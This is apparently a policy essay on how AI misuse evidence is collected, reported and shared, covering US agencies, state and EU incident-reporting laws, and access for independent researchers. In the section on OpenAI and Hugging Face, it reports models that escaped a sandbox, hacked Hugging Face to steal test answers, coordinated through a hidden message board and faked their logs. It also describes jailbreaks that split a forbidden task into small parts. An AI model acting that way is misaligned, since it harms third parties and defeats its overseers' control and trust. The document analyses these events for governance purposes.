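Andersen also wanted to get the design right so companies wouldn't feel the need to set up a separate group. But the Frontier Model Forum's agreement was almost a year old by then, and the draft for SAFE followed six months later. Whatever form the AI-ISAC takes, it will have to persuade companies to use it alongside channels they already control.

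The government set up Gold Eagle much faster. Trump ordered agencies to form it on 2 June, and they launched it on 14 July (Inside Privacy, 2026). It is a clearinghouse for software flaws, a central office that takes in reports and sorts them. AI models now find so many flaws that several companies may scan the same program while nobody scans another. Gold Eagle's staff try to coordinate the scanning, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and get patches to the people who need them. The White House (2026) said at the launch that this work had already begun.

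Gold Eagle doesn't deal with the misuse of models. If a bank uses Mythos to find a hole in a widely used program, Gold Eagle is the right place to report it. If a criminal uses the same model to exploit that hole, Gold Eagle can help close it, but its job doesn't include examining the criminal's account or prompts.

Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, raised a more basic doubt in CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. He said it may turn out that "phishing is still phishing" even when criminals use AI to do it. If so, existing ISACs can handle much AI-assisted crime, and a new hub should concentrate on new kinds of attack that AI makes possible. Daniel didn't claim to know whether that was true, and misuse evidence would help settle the question.

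The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual-use applications; and control of and accountability for models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

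The task force has split up its work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on an accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. In November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to Reuters reporting relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

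Michael's system is the closest the US government has come to a channel for misuse evidence, since many people use jailbreaks to get models to do forbidden things. In mid-October, the system had been assigned but not built. Nobody had explained whether labs would have to describe the users behind a jailbreak, or whether the government would share intelligence in return. If reports only go from labs to the government, labs will learn nothing from the system about the people they are dealing with, and it won't provide the main benefit Hersman sees in a hub.

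CISA, which has the most experience of working with companies on cybersecurity, has been absent from the task force's public work. Experts warned in Geller (2026), *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency is still involved in AI policy. The day after the task force first met, CISA joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the standards agency NIST in publishing voluntary advice on handling incidents during AI training, according to Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

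But CISA is much weaker than it was. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cuts have removed a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. Cybersecurity Dive reported that key AI security experts were among those who left, although Andersen insisted that the agency was ready to carry out Trump's order. Senior officials have also fought over who should be in charge. Sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved and Bessent thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

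All this weakens the claim that a government can bring the evidence together. A lab that caught a foreign group using its model to exploit an unknown software flaw might report the flaw to Gold Eagle, the jailbreak to Michael's system and the hackers to the FBI. Unless those offices shared their reports, each would have only part of the evidence, which is the problem a hub is supposed to solve.

Britain has a simpler set of institutions. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and studies how criminals could misuse them. Its National Cyber Security Centre advises companies and the public but is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so its staff who work with industry are close to those who hold secret intelligence. Both bodies still depend on what labs, most of them American, choose to tell them. Hersman thinks a joint centre with allies would take too long to negotiate.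 She would instead link the US centre to existing partnerships, such as the one between the American and British AI testing bodies, and perhaps later to the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, which adds Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Export controls would complicate these links too.

### Whether independent researchers could get in

No one has announced a way for independent researchers to get misuse evidence from any of these bodies. The closest is Executive Order 14409, in which Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order doesn't define "researchers", so officials could limit the term to people who work for labs or the government. The assessments would also cover what models can do in tests, not what people have used them for. Officials have held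 back some less sensitive material too. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced its framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but didn't release it publicly.

Gold Eagle accepts reports from third parties, so an outside researcher should be able to report a software flaw, but this doesn't give the government a way to share evidence with outsiders. Governments accept that outsiders are useful in software security. The day after Gold Eagle's launch, CISA, the NSA and their British, Dutch and Japanese counterparts published advice on how software makers should work with external security researchers. No comparable advice covers researchers who want to study how people misuse AI models.

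The task force is supposed to hear from public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But giving officials an opinion is very different from reading a lab's records. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies that had signed the September accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Those auditors may see more than any outsider has so far, but the labs will be their clients.

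Hersman's centre wouldn't include independent researchers as members either, though it might employ some of them. She mentions an IAPS idea for a "National AI Reserve Corps" of vetted experts whom the government could call up as temporary employees. An academic in the corps might see excellent evidence, but would be bound by government secrecy rules and probably couldn't publish a paper saying the government had got a case wrong.

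That matters because if a lab's safeguards failed and an agency missed the warning signs, neither of the hub's two parties would be eager to publicise the case. The June withdrawal also shows why a third party would help. The government thought a jailbreak was serious enough to pull two models, Anthropic thought it was narrow, and outsiders had little basis for judging beyond which of them they trusted more. Hersman already wants the centre to write less secret versions of its findings for lab staff without clearances. It could also write some for researchers, if its founders made that part of its job from the start.

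### Distrust between labs and the government

Labs have good reason to be wary of a hub, because the government that would receive their evidence can also shut down their products. Hersman, who supports closer ties, describes the government's conduct in June as "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" and thinks trust is running low.

An episode in October probably made labs more reluctant to volunteer information. Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had tried to fill in a practice visa form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. The White House responded by demanding that AI companies report such incidents immediately (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force's leaders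 then warned that slow notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". It's reasonable for officials to want prompt news of an AI system acting on a government website, but a lawyer at another lab might see that response and advise against volunteering anything.

Hersman replies that regular contact would reduce the distrust. If officials and lab staff exchanged evidence every week and practiced responding to invented crises together, they would know whom to call in a real one and what proof the other side would accept. This could well have made June less chaotic. But familiarity only helps with misunderstandings, and labs may already understand that the government could use their evidence against them. The record of the banks' FS-ISAC, which regulators couldn't look inside, is better evidence for the firewalls Hersman proposes than for regular meetings.

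Labs can rely on a firewall only if it outlasts the officials who promised it. Hersman wants codified oversight like that of the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from several agencies. She also warns that solutions needing new legal powers may arrive too late, and would rather start with imperfect solutions. A centre that opened quickly under existing powers might have to rely on promises that the next administration could drop. Labs might give such a centre useful technical information but would be less likely to share cases that made them look careless.

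Some cooperation has survived the distrust. On 8 December 2026 the NSA said it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that target "their models, research, and people", and denied that it was slowing down advances in technology (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). As with distillation, the labs are the likely victims, so their cooperation doesn't show that they would report cases in which their own models helped an attacker.

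For now, companies largely decide how, when and what to report when an AI system does something it shouldn't, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*. A hub with cleared staff and trustworthy firewalls would still receive only the misuse evidence that labs were willing to send.

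## The case for a legal duty to report

A company that reports a failure of its own safeguards risks lawsuits and bad press that a rival can avoid by hiding the same failure. Supporters of a legal duty to report therefore think voluntary channels will always miss the most embarrassing evidence. They want the law to define which events a company must report, to whom and how soon.

Labs publish a lot about misuse, but their threat reports are about successes, so they usually reflect well on the company. They don't show how often a lab noticed misuse months late or quietly fixed a hole in its safeguards. Candour can also backfire, as Anthropic found in October when it told the government about its model's visa applications. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information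 will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Requiring every company to report would remove much of that disadvantage.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

An event in July 2026 became the main example in this debate. It shows what a company discloses when it is at fault, though it isn't strictly a misuse case because nobody was misusing a model.

OpenAI (2026) explained that it was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym with the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity turned off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for downloading software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access. They then identified Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, as a possible source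 of the test's answers. The models broke in using stolen credentials and more unknown flaws, and took solutions from Hugging Face's database.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement five days later. It also gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access, and they reported in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a secret message board, 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

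OpenAI disclosed a lot voluntarily, but only after the victim had gone public, and it set the limits of the outside investigation. The investigation covered 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or internal investigation had worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes agents gaining administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident from May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes only after OpenAI disclosed its own.

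California already had a reporting law in force. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency services office, told state legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

### A regime modelled on nuclear power and aviation

More than a year earlier, Alejandro Ortega of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had proposed a much lower threshold in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Ortega wanted companies to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This would be a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose a serious threat to national security. It would rest on specific claims, such as that the model can't help someone without hacking expertise exploit flaws in realistic systems.

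An incident is then "any event which weakens a claim" in the case. If the company finds that a user got the kind of help it had ruled out, it has to report this even if nobody was harmed. Ortega prefers this to the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Lab staff may not know whether a planned attack on a water plant could plausibly succeed. With a case, they only have to compare the event with claims their company has already made.

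The regime has three stages. First, the company prepares by writing the case. When an incident occurs, the company notifies a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency coordinates any emergency response, such as warning the target of an attack. Once the danger has passed, the agency can investigate the cause, with access to the model and the company's records, and can order every relevant AI company to improve its safeguards.

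Ortega takes each stage from industries where an accident could kill thousands of people. Nuclear operators in the United States must report many failures that come nowhere near releasing radiation. In 2024 the operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment barrier had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor would melt down. Airlines must report an in-flight fire even if the plane lands safely. The third stage also has precedents. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the regulator began a research programme that led to new fire safety rules in 1980.

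The proposal gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, because a claim they never made can't become weaker. Ortega recognises this and suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But it is harder to tell when an event weakens a broader claim, and Ortega leaves the standard of evidence for later research.

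### The laws that passed

Legislators chose a much narrower trigger. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must report a "critical safety incident". The law has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
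- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

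Most misuse could fall only under the second category, which covers very little of it. If a terrorist group gets a model's help with a biological weapon, the developer has nothing to report under that category until the weapon has caused harm. AI-assisted hacking may not count, however much damage it does, if people stay in charge. In the GTG-1002 operation, the hackers picked the targets and approved major steps, which looks like meaningful oversight. On a plain reading, the group could have done $2 billion of damage and Anthropic would have had no duty to report it.

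Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

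New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same four categories, and Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois does too. New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). Developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also make rules that require more, including further information after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

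New York's law could have been much broader. An earlier State Senate bill counted unauthorised use of a model, critical failures of its controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested as safety incidents if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then replaced the act's text through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which uses California's definition. California's own bill had also become weaker in its last weeks, after talks involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and safety experts, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s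 to Finish Line*.

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold for harm. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce it began a year later. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

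- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is therefore enough, even if someone deliberately misused the model. The fundamental rights category might also cover some of the surveillance operations in Anthropic's September report, if they targeted people in Europe.

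Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | Ortega's proposal |
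|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe; also some deception by a model | Same as California | Serious harm, at a lower threshold | Any event that weakens a claim in the company's national security case |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A federal agency |
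| Does misuse without harm count? | No | No, unless new rules add it | Generally no | Yes, if it weakens a claim |
| What the public sees | Annual anonymised summary from 2027 | Annual anonymised summary from 2028 | No individual reports | Not specified |

The US Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in early December 2026, describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Two of them are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft unrelated to the SAFE exchange. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a failure that the company had decided it didn't have to report.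 But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is even weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

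### Two tests of the definitions

Suppose a user spends three weeks asking a model how to disable the controls of a city's water supply. The user splits the job into harmless-looking questions, and the model answers most of them. The lab then notices the pattern and bans the account. No attack follows, and the lab never learns whether the user gave up or moved to another company's model.

In California, the lab would have nothing to report, because the model didn't deceive anyone and the other three categories require harm. New York would treat the case the same way unless its new office wrote a broader rule. The lab wouldn't have to report it in Europe either, because a plan that never went ahead hasn't led to any of the listed harms. Under Ortega's proposal, the lab would probably have to call the agency within a day. In his own, very similar example, a company discovers that someone has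 used its model to prepare fake emails to staff at an electricity grid, and reports this after six hours. The agency warns the grid's operator before the attack begins, then gets the full log of the user's exchanges with the model and finds a new jailbreak in it.

New York's abandoned definition might also have covered the water case, as unauthorised use of a model. The lab would still have had to decide whether one user's questions were "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and lawyers would probably disagree about that.

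The Hugging Face event is harder to classify. In California, only the fourth category, deception by a model, could apply. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and ExploitGym tests hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In July, Arnold and Llerena also thought it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside researchers' later finding about faked logs makes deception much easier to argue, but Snow gave the state's view before they published it.

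It is still unclear whether the incident met the last requirement, a materially increased catastrophic risk. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, but this one injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena object to the whole approach because a developer often can't know whether an event involved deception or greater risk until someone has investigated it. They think an incident report should prompt that investigation, so the duty to report shouldn't depend on its findings.

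The EU's code fits the event better, since a cyberattack by a model can count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. But the Act covers models a company puts on the European market, and one of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Ortega's proposal, the most ambitious regime on paper, could also have missed the event because it covers only publicly deployed systems, although he notes that companies could write national security cases for internal use as well. New York's earlier bill would probably have applied, because the models acted in a way nobody had requested and the controls on them failed.

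OpenAI now wants part of this gap closed. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law would then cover conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face event, but the change wouldn't help with the water case. If legislators write the next amendments around escaped models, they may leave the rules on human misuse unchanged.

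### Noise and near misses

The Frontier Model Forum opposes broad reporting triggers. It warns that a duty to report near misses would discourage voluntary sharing. It also argues that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, so their reports won't be comparable. If one lab reports every suspicious account and another reports only successful attacks, the first will look more dangerous even if it is just more careful.

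A legal duty could also produce too many reports. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in about a year. If each ban had counted as an incident, the company would have filed around 16 reports a week on cyber misuse alone. An agency could read that many, but it would also receive reports from other labs, and under Ortega's 24-hour deadline most reports would arrive before anyone understood the case.

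Industries that collect reports of near misses deal with this problem mainly by specifying which events must be reported. Nuclear operators, for example, must report if the emergency cooling system switches on. That is easy to establish, and they don't have to judge whether the event "could have led to" a disaster. AI labs could similarly be required to report whenever a model reaches a network it had no permission to use, or whenever a user gets past the safeguards and obtains substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. Judging whether the help was substantial would still take some expertise, but much less than estimating the chance of 50 deaths.

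The comparison with nuclear power is limited, though, because reactors don't have millions of users, some of whom try to defeat the safety systems every day. Failed jailbreaks are routine, and an agency would learn little from them. A safeguard that failed is closer to Millstone's broken barrier, whether or not anyone used the failure to do harm.

Aviation also partly supports the Forum's argument. US airlines must report a defined list of serious events to accident investigators, while NASA's voluntary system collects reports of lesser problems. Much of aviation's knowledge of near misses comes from voluntary reports. An AI law could also combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, by requiring companies to report a short list of near misses and giving legal protection to those who volunteer the rest.

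Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden in other ways. Companies could file a simple notice first and provide the details after dealing with the problem. For less urgent events, they could send periodic reports, with some of the information anonymised and combined. In return, the law would cover many more events, especially ones that were unexpected or revealed a failure of safety or security.

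Near-miss reports might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, and a report then would have given officials two months' warning. But OpenAI had the same warning, and the tests continued. A state office that received a short statement but lacked the staff to question it or the power to order changes probably wouldn't have stopped them. Ortega's third stage, which gives an agency those powers, may therefore matter as much as his lower threshold.

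### What researchers would receive

Independent researchers would get very little from any of these rules. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The emergency services office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention researchers. The public can expect an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. That summary may contain almost nothing, because the year's best-known AI incident didn't qualify.

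New York's reports are confidential too, and its first summary isn't due until January 2028. The state's office may add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could publish useful detail about methods and failed safeguards. In Europe, the Commission must protect confidential information, though Arnold and Llerena point out that it can share some with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. The Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can ask the Commission to request information from a company. A few researchers might see evidence that way, but only for the panel's official work.

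Ortega's agency would hold the best material, including full transcripts, but his proposal gives outside researchers no access to it. They might still benefit indirectly. In his electricity grid example, the agency turns the jailbreak into new tests that companies must run before releasing a model. If the agency shared those tests, researchers could check whether the companies' fixes worked.

Researchers and other members of the public, as well as developers, can report critical safety incidents through a confidential portal at Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public, and it has no duty to tell a researcher what it found.

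## The case for access by independent researchers

Labs and government agencies both have an interest in how a misuse case is presented, because either may have failed to stop it. Supporters of independent access want outside researchers to see the records, or at least enough of them to check what labs and officials say. Without that access, they argue, everyone else has to guess when designing safeguards, tests and laws.

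Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* that outsiders can't verify the reports that companies such as OpenAI publish on propagandists who use their chatbots. So they tested chatbots from outside, sending election questions in ten languages to Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini and recording when each one refused to answer. They found large inconsistencies between languages. This method can reveal a gap in a safeguard, but not whether any propagandist has exploited it.

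*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists data that only the labs hold, including users' conversations, safety incident reports and internal test results. The study covers 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability that five AI companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the academic ones dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives and partly to researchers' lack of data.

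I wouldn't lean on those percentages.

Strauss and colleagues' paper counts come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, and academics could have studied several of these topics without a lab's logs. They also worry about much more than misuse, and complain that labs' disclosures concentrate on malicious users and ignore harm from ordinary commercial use. Their list of what outsiders can't see is more useful here than their paper counts.

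### Questions that need real misuse data

Researchers usually test safeguards with attacks they have invented or found online. A model might resist all of these and still help a patient user who splits a forbidden job into mundane tasks, as one Iranian actor did with Claude. Real transcripts would show which safeguards fail in practice, but the sample would have to include conversations that the lab's monitors missed, because the ones they caught are little help in identifying the monitors' weaknesses. Finding those would mean searching through ordinary users' conversations, which is a much bigger intrusion than reading the files of banned accounts.

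Transcripts can reveal problems that tests would miss if they send a model only one prompt at a time. In a study of a different harm, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Romantic messages and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations, which suggests that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on.

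Moore and colleagues didn't need a lab's permission because users and relatives gave them the logs, in some cases through a non-profit that first removed identifying details. Scammers and state hackers are unlikely to donate their logs, so data donation can't replace access to labs' records for most kinds of misuse.

Real records would also let researchers improve on labs' guesses about uplift, the extra harm that AI makes possible. With the transcripts of a hacking operation, they could list the tasks the model completed, discard the ones where it made things up, and time skilled people doing the rest without AI. The result would be rough, since the attackers might have been slower or faster than the people in the experiment. But it would provide better evidence for estimates such as Jacob Klein's that GTG-1002's work would have taken a team of ten.

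Labs and governments also rely on tests to decide which models are safe to release, and misuse data could show whether those tests predict misuse. Suppose a new model scores much higher than its predecessor on a virology benchmark, but malicious users get no more useful help from it because they lack laboratory skills. Regulators might then worry less about the score and more about who has those skills. If misuse instead rose sharply with the score, they would have good reason to tighten safeguards before the next high-scoring model is released.

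Labs have the staff and data to answer many of these questions quickly themselves. Anthropic's analysis of the accounts it banned for cyber misuse is an example. But no lab can compare its failures with its competitors' unless they all open their records, and a lab has little reason to publish a result that makes its product look bad.

### What researchers send to the labs

Researchers also have evidence to share, such as jailbreaks and other weaknesses they find, but they often don't know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that AI developers, security bodies such as CISA, and public databases of AI incidents use to collect reports of AI flaws. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some were security researchers, who tried out early versions of a new reporting form on real flaws they had found.

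The existing reporting forms have little in common. MITRE's ATLAS form has 53 fields, while OpenAI's form for security bugs has seven. Some systems take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and each developer's form covers only its own products. Most ask for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter accessed it, both of which engineers need to reproduce a problem. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

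Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports of flaws with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may therefore have to file five reports. If they tell only one company, the other four may stay vulnerable.

That finding might not account for private exchanges, such as those among the Frontier Model Forum's members. But a researcher who reports a flaw to one member cannot tell whether the others learn of it, and companies outside the Forum may never learn of it.

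Longpre and colleagues built a common form, also called FLARE-AI. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine what the form asks next. The reporter has to fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The software then writes a report in a standard machine-readable format, which the reporter can download or send to dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once.

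The form includes a question about abuse material because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime. It directs people reporting such material to the proper authorities and doesn't accept their reports.

FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports centrally, so there is no single collection of unfixed weaknesses for attackers to steal. But nobody can study the reports together unless the recipients publish or pool them. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped develop it, so it has a better chance of adoption than most academic proposals. However, the form doesn't require a company to reply or to tell the reporter whether criminals had already used the flaw.

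### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

A researcher checking whether a model will help with a cyberattack may send the same messages as an attacker. The model's developer may ban the account, and could argue that the researcher broke its terms of service or an anti-hacking law. The image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was documenting how its model reproduced scenes from films.

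Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who research its models in good faith and disclose what they find responsibly. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to ban them for that work, or at least gives them a fair way to appeal. Criminals would claim to be researchers, so the paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vet people in advance.

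A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy is about finding security flaws and may not cover someone who coaxes a chatbot into writing propaganda. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues still described safe harbours as essential and acknowledged that a better reporting form leaves open hard questions about researchers' liability.

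Safe harbours would make it safer to attack a model for research. They wouldn't give anyone a record of how other people misuse it.

### Twitter's archive of influence operations

Social media companies faced demands for this kind of record years before AI labs did, and Twitter largely met them. In October 2018 it released more than ten million tweets from 3,841 accounts it linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda company, and 770 accounts it thought came from Iran. Anyone could download the tweets, though the public version disguised the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers. Researchers could apply for the full data. Twitter kept adding campaigns until the archive held more than 200 million tweets.

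The account names let outsiders measure whether exposure to the Russian posts was linked to changes in people's attitudes or votes, which Twitter hadn't done. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues combined the Russian accounts with a survey that had followed about 1,500 American Twitter users through the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. They could study only one platform, and a survey of that size can miss small effects. Still, the results gave good reason to doubt the common assumption that the campaign swayed voters because it produced so many posts, and claims about AI propaganda need the same kind of test.

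Researchers also used Twitter's data to publish findings that were awkward for a government. In *Unheard Voice* (2022), the Stanford Internet Observatory and the analysis firm Graphika examined accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for covertly promoting pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia. Twitter named the United States and Britain as the presumed countries of origin, and Meta later linked its part of the network to people associated with the US military. The posts mostly failed to attract engagement, with the average tweet receiving less than one like. A hub run by the US government might well have withheld a case like this.

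Twitter still chose which campaigns to release and withheld most of the technical evidence behind its attributions, so researchers could study what the accounts did but often couldn't check who ran them.

In 2022 Twitter started a research consortium to give vetted members data on a wider range of moderation decisions. It opened applications that September, a month before Elon Musk bought the company. Many of the staff then left, and Reuters reported in January 2023 that the consortium had stalled. Twitter, now called X, also ended free access to its data feed that year. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) cites X's high fees as one example of platforms cutting back access to data. No law had obliged Twitter to share the archive or run the consortium, so a new owner could stop doing either.

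AI labs couldn't copy the archive directly, because most of the tweets had been public before Twitter removed them, while people generally expect their chatbot conversations to be private. A lab could more easily publish the propaganda a user posted than the conversation that produced it, but the conversation shows what the AI contributed.

### Vetted access under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, gives researchers a legal route to data that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) of the act covers data that anyone can see on the service. Article 40(4) covers internal data, but only for "vetted researchers", and works like this:

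1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, either at home or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision.
2. That regulator has 80 working days to check the application and write a "reasoned request" to the platform, according to Tech Policy Press.
3. The platform can ask the regulator to amend the request, and can ask for mediation if they disagree.
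4. The platform provides the data. It can suggest how, but under the European Commission's detailed rules the regulator has the final say.
5. The researcher has to keep to the terms and can lose access at any time, as the law firm Matheson points out.

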